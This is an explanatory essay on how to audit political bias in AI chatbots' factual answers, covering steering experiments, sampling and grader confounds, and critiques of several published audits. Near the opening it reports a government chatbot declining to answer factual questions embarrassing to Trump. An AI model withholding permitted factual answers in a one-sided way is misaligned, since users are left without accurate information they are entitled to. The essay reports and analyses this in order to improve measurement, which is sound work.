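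The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the administration had altered the chatbot's settings, though Fortune's headline on Weissert's report attributed the change to the White House. The GSA did not immediately respond to questions about the chatbot's guardrails, and the White House said only that updates would continue.

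It is also uncertain whether the refusals favoured a party. They covered several facts that embarrass Trump, but on 30 September the chatbot still contradicted his claim that the country had its worst inflation ever under Biden. A rule designed to protect Trump from contradiction should have blocked that answer, unless it was badly written, while a general rule against discussing elections and scandals would have allowed it. As with Meta AI's refusal rule, the most useful evidence would be a list of what the rule covered. Without that list, a tester could have asked in the same hour about Bill Clinton's impeachment and Hunter Biden's felony convictions. If the chatbot had repeatedly answered those questions but declined the ones about Trump, a partisan rule would have become much more likely.

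### Looking inside the model

Anyone can inspect the internal numbers of an open-weight model, so researchers can look there for information missing from its answers. Tam looked for information about political party in Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. When asked which party's legislator had written a tweet, the model was right 64.4% of the time. The partisan direction in its activations ranked pairs of tweets correctly about 94% of the time. These scores aren't directly comparable, since many tweets contain no sign of party and the model still had to name a party. Even so, the gap suggests that Llama has more information about party than its answers show.

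The same approach could test knowledge of facts. A researcher could train a simple classifier on the model's activations to tell true statements from false ones on non-political topics, then apply it to statements about political events that the model denies. If the classifier labeled a statement that the Butler shooting happened as true while the model denied it, the model would probably have the information. But the classifier might just be detecting which statements sound plausible, so the researcher would need to include false statements that sound as plausible as the true ones.

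Tam's main experiment changed the activations. The model processes text in 32 successive layers, and Tam intervened at the 18th. If h stands for the activations there and w for the partisan direction, scaled to length 1, removing the partisan component means replacing h with

h − (h · w)w

Steering instead pushes h further along w toward one party, by 15–30% of its length. Tam tried this on 150 prompts. When steered left, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with praise for a "more equitable and effective" system. When steered right, it predicted "a nightmare for taxpayers". The model's advice on where to live also changed, but its advice on which car to buy did not.

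These changes don't show that the direction causes the factual errors the model ordinarily makes. Tam prompted the model for opinions and predictions, most of which have no correct answer, and did not measure accuracy by party. Pushing the model strongly along the direction can also have effects that its normal activity along that direction doesn't.

Some of the steered answers contained falsehoods. When steered right, the model attributed an apparently invented quotation about tax increases to the Republican congressman Mo Brooks. But it also invented a newspaper byline for the legal commentator Jonathan Turley after Tam had removed the partisan component. The direction may therefore influence whom the model misquotes without being the reason it invents sources. Steering right also did not always produce right-wing answers, since the model still argued against repealing Obamacare.

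To test the causal claim, a researcher would first measure the gap in errors. Suppose a model denies 14% of the facts it knows that favour Republicans and 4% of those that favour Democrats. The researcher would remove the partisan direction and ask the same questions again, then repeat the test with randomly chosen components of the same size removed instead. If the gap fell from 10 points to 2 without the partisan direction but stayed near 10 without the random components, and accuracy on non-political facts didn't change, the direction would very probably be part of the cause. A gap that remained would be harder to interpret. Some of Tam's outputs still leaned towards one party after the removal, perhaps because the model represents party along several directions or rebuilds the signal in later layers.

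## Can the choice of questions and graders create apparent bias?

A model with no political lean can still make more errors about one party because of the claims an auditor happened to choose. Suppose a model wrongly accepts 20% of false claims and wrongly rejects 10% of true ones, whichever party they favour. The auditor gives it 100 claims that favour party A, of which 80 are false, and 100 that favour party B, of which 40 are false:

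Party A: 80 × 20% + 20 × 10% = 18 errors

Party B: 40 × 20% + 60 × 10% = 14 errors

The 4-point gap comes entirely from the mix of claims. In 16 of the 18 errors about party A, the model accepted a falsehood that helps the party, and in the other two it rejected a truth. The gap is still easy to misread as bias against party A. A more sceptical model that accepted 10% of false claims and rejected 20% of true ones would reverse the gap, making 12 errors about party A and 16 about party B.

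Auditors can avoid this by comparing error rates on false claims and true claims separately, which they have to do anyway to calculate sensitivity and threshold. An auditor who wants a single figure can weight the two error rates equally, which gives 15% for each party with either model.

Even when a test has equal numbers of true and false claims, its choice of subjects can affect how biased a model appears. Törnberg and Schimmel found that models were closer to Democrats on 57–63% of all 1,540 survey questions they used, but on 75–82% of the 293 that divided the parties most. Those were questions of opinion, but a factual test made up of the most heated topics could exaggerate a lean in the same way.

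### Why fact-check archives are not random samples

Fact-checkers' archives are a convenient source of test questions because each claim comes with a verdict. DeVerna and colleagues collected 24,611 claims from PolitiFact. But fact-checkers have limited time, so they pick claims that seem doubtful, harmful or likely to spread, and most of those turn out to be false.

The imbalance between false and true claims can be extreme. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (Chuai, Renault and colleagues, 2026) used a model to score how misleading millions of posts on X were, and checked the scoring on 2,159 PolitiFact claims. Of these, 1,758 were false, 200 mostly false, 134 mostly true and 67 true. GPT-5.4 mini correctly classified 92.3% of the false and mostly false claims but only 52.2% of the true and mostly true ones. Overall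 it was right about 89% of the time, slightly less than the 91% it would have scored by calling every claim false.

In the example above, error rates like these would produce a much larger gap. The model would get about 16 of party A's claims wrong and 32 of party B's, twice as many for the party with more true claims. Part of the imbalance comes from the researchers' cut-off score for calling a claim misleading. A higher cut-off would have mislabeled fewer true claims but missed more false ones. The full-sized GPT-5.4, with its own cut-off, did better on true claims (65.7%) and slightly worse on false ones (90.8%).

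True claims in a fact-checking archive are also unusually hard to judge, because somebody doubted them enough to check. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5.4 mini gave PolitiFact's true and mostly true claims an average misleadingness score of 0.73, compared with 0.58 for the true posts in a separate set that student assistants had labelled. A model that rejects many of the archive's true claims might do much better on ordinary political facts.

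The selection of statements can also differ by party. In *Is Fact-Checking Politically Neutral?* (2023), Chuai, Zhao and colleagues examined 35,014 statements that PolitiFact and the fact-checking site Snopes had rated between 2008 and 2023. Compared with true statements, false ones were 88.1% more likely to mention Democrats and 26.5% less likely to mention Republicans. Many of the statements were attacks, so this doesn't mean that Democrats made more false statements. For example, one false claim from 2016 was that WikiLeaks had shown how John Podesta, Hillary Clinton's campaign chairman, rigged the polls. It mentions a Democrat but helps Republicans if people believe it. Among statements that mentioned politicians, the false ones were more likely than the true ones to be pro-Republican.

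An auditor who sorted such an archive by the politician mentioned could therefore get the opposite mix from one who sorted it by the party each claim helps. Only the second method fits the definition of partisan valence. Trump, Biden, Obama, Clinton and Nancy Pelosi appear in 39.4% of the archive's statements that mention any politician, so a model's errors about those five could decide the result. The archive also has no record of the claims that fact-checkers passed over, so nobody can tell from it whether falsehoods about Democrats were more common or just more likely to be checked.

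*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent* (2026) describes a better way to build a test. The researchers collected 200 recent political headlines, half of them false, and asked 356 people how good each would be for Democrats or Republicans if it were true. They then drew 33 headlines at random from each of four groups: true and false headlines favouring the left, and true and false headlines favouring the right. The test therefore had equal numbers of true and false headlines favouring each side, but all the false headlines came from fact-checking sites, while 62% of the true ones came from Reuters and the Associated Press. A model might recognise many true headlines by their sober style. If one party's true headlines came mostly from news agencies and the other's mostly from fact-checks, the second party's would probably be harder to identify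 as true.

Using real users' questions creates a different problem. *@Grok Is This True?* analysed 1,671,841 fact-check requests that X users made to Grok and Perplexity in 2025. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and the reverse was true for Perplexity. If the two groups asked about different claims, that alone could make the chatbots' error rates differ.

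### Does one party spread more falsehoods?

Several studies suggest that false claims on social media don't favour both parties equally often, so even a random sample of claims may not give each party the same mix. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, followed 9,000 Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag before the 2020 election and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the Trump group and 4.5% of the Biden group. But the Trump group had shared about four times as many links to low-quality news sites, so even a neutral rule against misinformation would have led to more suspensions of Trump supporters.

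The researchers say unequal suspensions can't show whether Twitter was biased, and they don't claim that it was unbiased. David Rand, one of the researchers, said the point would be the same if liberals had shared more misinformation and been suspended more often (Mosleh, 2024, *Social media users’ actions, rather than biased policies, could drive differences*).

Critics reply that if the journalists and academics who decide what counts as misinformation are mostly liberal, conservatives will seem to share more of it whatever they post. Mosleh and colleagues tested this by having eight professional fact-checkers and politically balanced groups of ordinary people rate the same 60 news sites. The gap between conservatives and liberals in sharing misinformation was about fourfold under both sets of ratings, and it remained large when only Republicans' ratings counted.

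This is good evidence that left-leaning raters didn't create the gap. It is weaker evidence about individual claims, because the raters judged whole sites, so an accurate article on a distrusted site counted as low-quality. People may also distrust sites they have never heard of.

In *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025) looked at individual posts instead. They used Community Notes, a system on X in which users write corrections to posts and other users rate them. X displays a note only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Among 218,382 English-language notes proposed from January 2023 to June 2024, 1.5 times as many were on Republicans' posts as on Democrats'. Among the 19,569 notes that raters of differing views found helpful, the ratio was 2.3. A random sample of posts contained more from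 Democrats, so the difference wasn't due to Republicans posting more.

The rise from 1.5 to 2.3 is the most informative part of the result. If Democratic users had inflated the first figure by flagging their opponents unfairly, Republican raters should have blocked many of those notes, and the ratio should have fallen. Partisan flagging does happen. Users proposed 1,011 notes on Joe Biden's posts, but only 13 passed.

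Agreement between opponents is still not the same as truth. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) analysed 1.9 million notes in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* and concluded that the requirement for agreement lets polarising content escape correction. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a rumour that one update of the Los Angeles vote count contained no ballots for the candidate Spencer Pratt. The county's records quickly disproved it, but no note appeared. If one party's falsehoods are more often divisive in this way, the 2.3 ratio would be wrong, though we don't know in which direction. GPT-5.4 mini's scores point to the same weakness, since the model rated posts whose notes were still waiting for agreement almost as misleading (0.716) as posts with displayed notes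 (0.732).

An auditor doesn't need to know which party spreads more falsehoods to test for bias. If the findings are right, an accurate chatbot asked about a random sample of social media posts will contradict Republicans more often, so the number of contradictions doesn't measure bias. The auditor can still compare the chatbot's error rates on false claims that favour each party, and do the same for true claims. A random sample is still useful for estimating how often users get wrong answers in practice.

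Auditors can also apply the same tests to their own answer key. If a model seems biased against Republicans under a key that Democrats find fair, or the reverse, the auditors can have the other party's supporters mark the claims and see whether the gap remains.

### Does training for truth produce a lean?

An experiment by Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, reported in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024), raised the possibility that making a model more truthful could itself push it to the left. They studied reward models, which score possible answers during tuning so that the main model learns to produce answers that score highly. They trained small open models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, after removing the little political content they found. The sets covered science, Wikipedia facts, everyday facts and questions that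 tend to draw false answers from models. The reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and training set, the left-leaning statements scored higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left.

The results by topic don't give much support to the idea that models trained to recognise truth prefer left-leaning statements because those statements fit the facts more often. The lean was far stronger on labour unions than on climate change, where the scientific evidence most clearly favours one side. On taxes and the death penalty, the truth-trained models preferred right-leaning statements, and scientific facts and Wikipedia entries can't settle whether the death penalty is just.

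Alternatively, the models may have already learned to associate careful factual prose with left-leaning positions, if the two often appear together in the web text used for earlier training. Rewarding such prose could then also raise the scores of left-leaning positions. The lean would be a side effect of that earlier text, and more truthful training data would not necessarily remove it.

The lean might also be an accident of wording, since GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements. Fulay and colleagues tested for this with a much simpler model that learns only from short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean when they trained it on the everyday facts, which AI models had also written, but not when they trained it on the other three sets. Wording may therefore explain the results for the everyday facts, but the researchers leave the cause of the rest open. Training the same models to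 reward the false statements would be a useful further test. The lean should reverse if truth caused it, but might stay the same if it came from exposure to factual text.

The experiment has limited bearing on factual errors in current chatbots. The largest model had 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is small by today's standards, and most of the political statements were opinions.

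Later work came closer to factual questions. For *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025), researchers asked Llama 3.1 to write passages supporting or criticising claims, as evidence for automated fact-checking. The model refused to write supporting passages more often than critical ones, including for claims about Trump, and the paper treats this as a systematic bias that could disadvantage some perspectives. But if most of the claims were false, as they are in fact-checkers' archives, a model that avoids writing falsehoods would show the same pattern. A test for political bias would have to compare how often the model refuses to support true claims that favour each party.

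### Graders with a lean of their own

Even when the questions are well chosen, the grading can create apparent bias. In large audits, the grader is usually another language model, which makes its own mistakes. Suppose a chatbot gets 20% of questions wrong, whether the correct answer favours party A or party B. The grader recognises every wrong answer, but it also marks as wrong 5% of the correct answers favouring party A and 15% of those favouring party B. The audit will report error rates of 24% and 32%, and the 8-point gap will be due entirely to the grader's mistakes.

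Using several graders helps only if they make different mistakes. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three judges that its researchers had found to differ politically: Grok 4.1 on the right, GPT-4.1 mini on the left and Claude 3.7 Sonnet between them. The judges agreed closely (κ, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.84–0.91). A clearly left-leaning answer averaged 50.1 and a clearly right-leaning one −62.3. But a balanced answer, which should have scored about zero, averaged 15.5, with all three judges close to that figure. Either the judges misplace the centre in the same way or the balanced answer leaned slightly left. One sample answer isn't enough to tell which, and averaging the judges' scores doesn't remove the offset.

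This is a reason to choose graders that differ from one another. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) paired Grok with DeepSeek because most leading models share similar politics, though it acknowledges that the evidence about Grok's own politics is mixed.

Hiding identities from the grader is a more direct check. In their study of international conflicts, Abboud and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 grade all the answers and a Chinese model, GLM-4.7, grade them again. Both models then regraded some answers with the countries' names hidden, and the scores changed only slightly. Two people also graded 50 pairs without seeing the models' grades, and agreed reasonably well with Claude.

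Hiding names works better for judging tone than for checking facts, because a grader can't check whether a gunman shot at "Politician X". For facts, the auditor can instead write the correct answer in advance and ask the grader only whether the chatbot's reply matches it. This reduces the influence of the grader's political beliefs, but whoever writes the correct answer can still introduce bias.

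A grader without an answer key may also share the chatbot's mistakes. In *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer (2023) had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Meta rate the credibility of thousands of news sites from their web addresses alone. The models' ratings correlated strongly with each other (0.79 on average) but only moderately with those of human experts (0.50). Agreement between models from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

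To look for a political lean, the researchers subtracted the expert rating from each model's rating for 2,683 American sites. For seven of the nine models, this difference was significantly higher for left-leaning sites than for right-leaning ones. Ordinary imprecision is unlikely to explain this. Experts rated the left-leaning sites higher on average, so a model that bunched its ratings toward the middle would have shown the opposite pattern.

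The result still depends on whether the experts rated sites fairly. If they were too harsh on left-leaning sites, a fair model would look left-leaning, and if they were too generous, the models' real lean would be larger than measured. The researchers acknowledge that such bias could affect their findings. They also found that the average of the ratings a model gave when playing a Democrat and a Republican was usually more accurate than either rating alone. But telling the model to act as an independent worked about as well, so auditors gain little from simulating partisans.

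*News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans* (Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt, 2026) compared three open models' ratings of 27 American and 20 German news outlets with those of experts and the public. The models' ratings were consistently close to the experts'. For American outlets they were also closest to the views of the centre-left, while for German outlets the pattern was mixed. Some of the agreement with experts may come from memory, since 1.8% of one model's explanations named a rating organisation that the study had used as a source. A grader that performs well on American sources may therefore be repeating published ratings, and its political lean may not carry over to another country.

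An alternative is to use human raters with opposing politics, and Community Notes shows that they can grade large numbers of AI-written factual claims. R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026) counted 31,464 AI-written notes over seven months. Of these, 18.0% won agreement across viewpoints, more than double the rate for human notes, but the AI writers may have picked easier posts. *Can LLMs Contribute to Cooperative Fact-Checking?* describes a fairer comparison, in which raters judged 1,614 AI-written notes and 1,332 human ones on the same posts.

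But an audit shouldn't copy the rule for displaying notes. More than four-fifths of the AI-written notes didn't get enough agreement to be displayed, and many of those may have been accurate. An auditor who counted every disputed answer as wrong would measure how divisive the subject was.

### Wrong, disputed and missing facts

Graders also need to agree on what kind of fault they are marking. Three kinds are easy to confuse in political answers.

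| Fault | Example | What the grader needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong fact | "Nobody shot at Trump in Butler" | A record of the event |
| Disputed statistic | "Violent crime fell in 2022" | Every credible measure, with its date |
| Omitted fact | Trump's charges over classified documents, without the judge's dismissal of the case | A list, written in advance, of facts a fair answer includes |

The FBI first reported that violent crime fell in 2022, while a government survey of victims showed a rise. A chatbot that gives either figure with its source has made no factual error. But if the answer key accepts only the FBI's figure, a chatbot that uses the survey will seem to make errors that help whichever party was out of power. The fair test is whether the chatbot applies the same standard to both parties, such as always using the latest official figure, or switches to whichever measure suits one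 party.

Using professional verdicts doesn't remove this difficulty. In the study of fact-check requests on X, human fact-checkers agreed with one another only 64.0% of the time. Results also depend on the rating scale. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier test in which GPT-3 was right about nearly 70% of PolitiFact's claims when the researchers reduced the verdicts to true or false. On the full six-point scale, it correctly labelled only 10% of the "True" claims and 47% of the "Mostly true" ones. An auditor who treats "half true" as false will record different errors from one who leaves such claims out. That choice could affect one party's results more than the other's, because the parties may not have equal numbers of these claims.

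Omissions can favour a party even when every sentence is correct. Suppose a chatbot mentions in 40 of 100 answers that a judge dismissed the documents case against Trump, and in 80 of 100 that prosecutors never charged Biden over the documents found at his home. A fact-checker would find no false statements, but readers would see the fact that helps Biden twice as often. No answer can include everything, so to call this gap bias, graders would have to decide beforehand that the two facts are equally important, and people from both parties should take part in that decision.

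In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), model judges separately mark whether an answer leaves out one side's facts or arguments, uses loaded framing, treats one position as the only defensible one, or makes moral judgements that go beyond the evidence. None of these marks covers false statements, so an answer could pass all four and still deny a real event. An audit of factual errors needs a fifth mark for false statements, with a separate error rate for each party.

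## What do the existing audits show once these confounds are checked?

Only one of the best-known recent audits of chatbots and American politics reports how often chatbots got facts wrong in each side's favour. The research institute Just Facts asked four chatbots 100 multiple-choice questions, and its president, James Agresti, described the results in *Artificial Ignorance* (Issues & Insights, 2026).

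Four other audits looked for a political lean. *NewsBench* (2026), from the audit company Forum AI, graded chatbots' answers to news questions for accuracy, neutrality and source quality. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* describes a test in which researchers gave seven chatbots two political quizzes. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Washington Post, 2026) tested models on policy questions. The Washington Free Beacon's *‘It Was a Fatal Right-Wing Terrorist Incident’* collected answers about the killing of Charlie Kirk.

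Two more audits measured accuracy on election questions without recording which party the errors helped. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni, 2026) analysed 2,400 answers for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which studies disinformation and extremism. The Dewey Square Group, a consulting firm, tested seven chatbots for a non-profit, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of an NPR report.

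Eight checks help separate political bias from other causes of error. An audit should include true and false items, mirrored pairs, a non-political baseline and a control for recency. It should also log the chatbots' sources, repeat each question, hide the chatbots' identities from the graders and publish its data. A question mark in the table means the point is undetermined.

| Audit | True and false items | Mirrored pairs | Non-political baseline | Recency control | Logged sources | Repeated runs | Blind grading | Open data |
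|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NewsBench | No | Some | Unmatched | Partly | Citations | No | ? | ? |
| Just Facts | Partly | No | No | No | Citations | No | n/a | Yes |
| Brookings | No | No | No | No | One chatbot | 3 | n/a | Yes |
| Washington Post | No | No | No | No | ? | 5 | ? | Code |
| Free Beacon | No | Partly | No | No | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| ISD | False only | No | No | Partly | Citations | No | ? | On request |
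| Dewey Square | ? | ? | ? | ? | Citations | ? | ? | ? |

"Citations" means the auditors recorded the links in the answers, which may differ from the pages the chatbot read. "n/a" means the chatbots chose from fixed options, so graders had little to judge.

### Errors and slant in 12,500 news answers

Forum AI's *We're Teaching AI to Think Like World-Class Experts* describes how the company gathered topics from a wide variety of online data and interviewed experts at length about what makes a good answer. The experts came from both parties and included former cabinet officials, economists and journalists. Forum AI turned their standards into criteria for AI judges. It then put 3,136 questions to Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7, ChatGPT (running GPT-5.5) and Gemini 3.1 Pro and collected 12,542 answers, or one per chatbot for almost every question. A single answer could therefore be a fluke, but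 flukes should mostly average out over thousands of questions.

| Chatbot | Answers with a factual error | Direction of neutrality failures | Direction on election questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9% | 16 left for every 1 right | 92% left |
| Gemini | 25% | 5 left for every 1 right | 90% left |
| Claude | 41% | 13 left for every 1 right | 100% left |
| Grok | 43% | 4 right for every 1 left | 76% right |

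About 30% of all the answers contained a factual error, and almost a quarter failed on neutrality. The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), a Bloomberg report, gives the most widely reported figure, that 90% of answers about elections failed on accuracy, bias or source selection. But about 36% of the election answers contained a factual error, so at least 54% failed only on bias or source selection.

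The error rates come from the least tested part of the system. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), a companion paper about the judges, presents validation results only for neutrality and source quality. Judging accuracy requires extra components to extract each claim from an answer and verify it, which the paper describes as "at an earlier stage of validation". Forum AI also reported that its judges reached 86% agreement with the experts' consensus, but that is less impressive if most answers are acceptable. If the experts would fail a quarter of the answers, a judge that passed everything would agree with them 75% of the time.

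Longer answers are also more likely to fail, because a single false claim is enough. Suppose every claim from every chatbot has a 2% chance of being false. An answer with five claims would then contain an error about 10% of the time, and one with 25 claims about 40% of the time, which is roughly the difference between ChatGPT and Claude. Forum AI reported that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors, and called this one of its "sharpest findings". Length could produce that result too, if detailed answers have both more citations and more claims. Measuring errors per claim would show how much of the difference between chatbots comes from the length of their answers.

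Recency had a clear effect. Statement's *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* reports error rates of 44% on breaking news and 26% on lasting topics. Error rates also varied by subject, from 27% on the economy, prices and tariffs to 45% on Iran and war powers, although the Iran topic was also more recent. But if every question was either breaking or lasting, these figures imply that only about a fifth were breaking. Dropping the breaking-news questions would lower the overall error rate by three or four points, so most of the errors have some other cause.

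Forum AI's results give the political direction of the neutrality failures but not of the factual errors, which is their biggest gap for finding political bias in facts. The examples of errors don't all favor one side. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT all made mistakes about childcare costs that exaggerated how unusual the United States is, which helps the case for more public funding. Grok overstated the damage to Iran's forces, which favors the Trump administration. Gemini told a user that health insurance premiums under the Affordable Care Act were rising by 65–67% in Arkansas, when the approved average was about 22%, an error either party could use. Claude confused two names and attributed two quotations from Representative Adelita Grijalva to Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier, which favors neither side. Forum AI picked these examples, so they don't show which kind of error was most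 common among the roughly 3,700 answers with errors.

### Can a chatbot lean without getting facts wrong?

ChatGPT made the fewest factual errors, but its neutrality failures were the most skewed to the left. A model can apparently slant its answers without making many false statements. ChatGPT's factual errors could still be partisan, too. About 280 of its answers, or 9%, contained an error, and that rate would be the same if 200 of them had helped Democrats and 80 had helped Republicans.

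The ratios also make the chatbots look more different than they are. A ratio of 16 to 1 means that 94% of the slanted failures leaned left, and 13 to 1 means 93%. On election questions, Claude's failures were more one-sided than ChatGPT's. The ratio doesn't depend on how often a chatbot fails, so chatbots with 17 and 1,700 slanted answers could both score 16 to 1.

Among the four chatbots, the ones with higher error rates tended to have less lopsided failures. The rank correlation is −0.8, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. But four chatbots can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a correlation at least this strong in either direction would arise by chance one time in three. Even a perfect correlation would arise one time in 12. With only four chatbots, which also differ in their search tools, their training and probably the length of their answers, we can't tell whether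 lean and error are generally related.

Forum AI could learn much more from the individual answers by checking, for each chatbot, whether those that fail on neutrality contain more errors than its other answers on the same topics, and whether the errors favour the side the answer leans toward. The strength of any link between slant and factual error would help show whether they have a common cause or are separate problems.

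The strongest claim *NewsBench* supports is that Grok's presentation leaned further right than that of the other three models, given the same questions and judges. The absolute direction of each model's lean is less certain, because it depends on where the judges place the centre and which questions Forum AI chose. ChatGPT changed sides to match the framing of the voter ID questions. If it does so generally, a set with more left-wing than right-wing framings would make it look left-leaning. The choice of questions can't easily explain why Grok leaned the other way on the same set.

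Anthropic said it would welcome the chance to review the underlying data, and that it trains Claude to be even-handed. The other three companies didn't comment to Bloomberg. Statement asked the chatbots, and Grok suggested that drawing heavily on posts from X might cause some of its errors. That hypothesis is reasonable, but a chatbot's own explanation isn't evidence for it.

### One hundred multiple-choice questions

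Just Facts wrote questions that invite a falsehood popular with one political side. For example, it asked whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other country. The correct answer is no, but President Trump has claimed that it does, so this counts as a right-wing falsehood. It also asked whether inflation-adjusted government funding per college student had risen or fallen since 2000. Funding has risen by 31%, but Elizabeth Warren and Bernie Sanders have said that it fell.

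| Chatbot | Correct on right-wing falsehoods | Correct on left-wing falsehoods | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 94% | 75% | 19 points |
| Gemini | 91% | 76% | 15 points |
| Claude | 91% | 81% | 10 points |
| Grok | 73% | 84% | −11 points |

These percentages, and the total of 74 wrong answers, imply that 67 questions concerned left-wing falsehoods and only 33 concerned right-wing ones, so one answer about a right-wing falsehood is worth three percentage points. Only ChatGPT's difference was statistically significant at the 95% level. If the four chatbots' results are independent, the chance that at least one would show a significant difference by luck is nearly one in five. Agresti compares the differences to grades on a single test, not to an average over a term.

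The four chatbots averaged 79% on the questions about left-wing falsehoods and 87% on the others. A political lean shared by most of the chatbots could explain the gap, but so could harder questions or more answer options. The two questions above had two options each, while one about child hunger had three, so a chatbot that guessed would do worse on it. Without matched pairs or non-political questions of known difficulty, there is no way to tell what caused the gap.

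Difficulty can't explain why the chatbots differed from each other on the same questions. ChatGPT scored 21 points higher than Grok on right-wing falsehoods and 9 points lower on left-wing ones. These gaps add up to 30 points, about 2.7 times the standard error if the answers are independent, though picking the two most different chatbots exaggerates the total. This is the best evidence in the seven audits that different chatbots' factual errors can lean in different political directions. It doesn't show where the difference arises. Grok could be treating evidence as fairly as ChatGPT does but finding different pages when it searches.

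The way Just Facts asked the questions weakens the result somewhat. It uploaded all of them in one spreadsheet, so a chatbot's early answers could have influenced its later ones. Gemini answered questions that weren't in the spreadsheet, then responded that it couldn't read the file. Many of the questions and their answers were also already on Just Facts' website. ChatGPT and Grok mentioned Just Facts in the reasoning text they displayed, and Claude cited it three times, so some correct answers may have come from Just Facts itself. The links don't reliably show where the other answers came from, because only 46% of the 419 sources were real and valid, and 86 of the web addresses had apparently never existed.

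The answer key is debatable in places. One question was whether the total death rate in the main trials of the Pfizer and Moderna COVID-19 vaccines was higher among people who got the vaccine or the placebo. The rate was 13% higher in the vaccine group, but so few people died that the difference was not statistically significant, and the key's answer is "About the same". Claude answered "Vaccine", which Just Facts counted as a right-wing falsehood even though it matches the raw figures. Accepting that answer would raise Claude's score on right-wing falsehoods from 91% to 94%.

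Just Facts did several things better than the larger audits. It set its analysis plan before asking any questions, revised the plan after comments from three academics, and published the questions, answers and documentation. Four of the five academics it later asked to review the study replied, all favourably. Issues & Insights reports no reply from the companies. A panel with members from both parties could use the published data to check the answer key and rate the difficulty of the questions, then recalculate the differences.

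### Tests of opinion

The Post and Brookings tests were about opinions, so neither can show a bias in factual errors. They are still useful for checking whether a chatbot has a stable political lean that could carry over to facts.

Schaul asked models more than two dozen policy questions written by researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford, and limited each answer to 30 words. He marked whether each answer gave a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning ones once. Google's Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* adds that Claude Opus 4.8 gave only left-leaning arguments in 43% of its answers and both sides in 57%.

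Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context. The objection is fair because the original academic study allowed longer answers, and a 30-word limit may force a model to leave something out. But Gemini's results show that the limit doesn't force an answer to be one-sided, and the limit doesn't explain why the omitted side was usually the political right.

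OpenAI and Google said they couldn't reproduce the one-sided answers. Chance is unlikely to be the reason, because the Post asked each question five times and found the balance of arguments fairly stable. A second AI model also agreed with the reporter's categories in 98% of cases. However, the Post tested the models through an API, and the consumer products may have different instructions. The test supports the claim that most of these models favour left-leaning arguments when they have to be brief, but it doesn't show how they would answer at normal length.

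Brookings used the Political Compass and a 16-question quiz from the Pew Research Center. The researchers asked each question three times in new conversations and kept the most common answer. If a chatbot declined, they told it up to five times to choose one of the options. Gemini refused throughout. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often refused too, and sometimes picked an option while stating that the choice was arbitrary. A forced, arbitrary choice is weak evidence of how a chatbot answers ordinary questions. The researchers also call the quizzes an imperfect measure.

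Grok's results suggest that a lean in one kind of test may not appear in another. In the Brookings study, Grok moved to the right of its earlier position on the Political Compass, but Pew's quiz classified it as an "establishment liberal". Three later audits tested Grok 4.3. It leaned right in *NewsBench* and did worse on right-wing falsehoods in the Just Facts test, but in the Post's test it gave left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones. Arya, a chatbot from the right-wing social network Gab, was the most conservative of the seven that Brookings tested, yet in the Post's test it gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one. Arya may have changed between the two tests, but the three later audits of Grok disagreed about a single version. The same model seems to lean differently on policy arguments, news coverage and multiple-choice questions about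 facts.

Slanted citations don't always produce answers with the same slant either, so an auditor who judges a chatbot's opinions by its citations alone can get their direction wrong. Truth Search, the chatbot of Trump's social network Truth Social, cited only a handful of outlets, all of them conservative, and often their articles had little to do with the question. Its answers nevertheless scored as liberal on both scales of the Political Compass, and Pew's quiz classified it as "outsider left". The chatbot runs on Perplexity's technology, and Brookings suggests that its owners had changed little besides the sources.

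### Questions about the Kirk killing

The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative news site, asked chatbots to name a recent US assassination "motivated by right-wing ideology". ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity named the killing of Charlie Kirk, but ChatGPT added that investigators had not confirmed a right-wing motive. Utah officials and court documents described the accused, Tyler Robinson, as left-leaning, and he texted his partner that he had had enough of Kirk's "hatred".

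The question's wording pushed the chatbots toward this error. It implied that such an assassination had happened recently, and Kirk's was by far the most famous recent one. Articles about his assassination also often use the word "right-wing" to describe him. Chatbots often accept false premises even when politics isn't involved, so one with no political lean might name Kirk whichever ideology the question mentioned.

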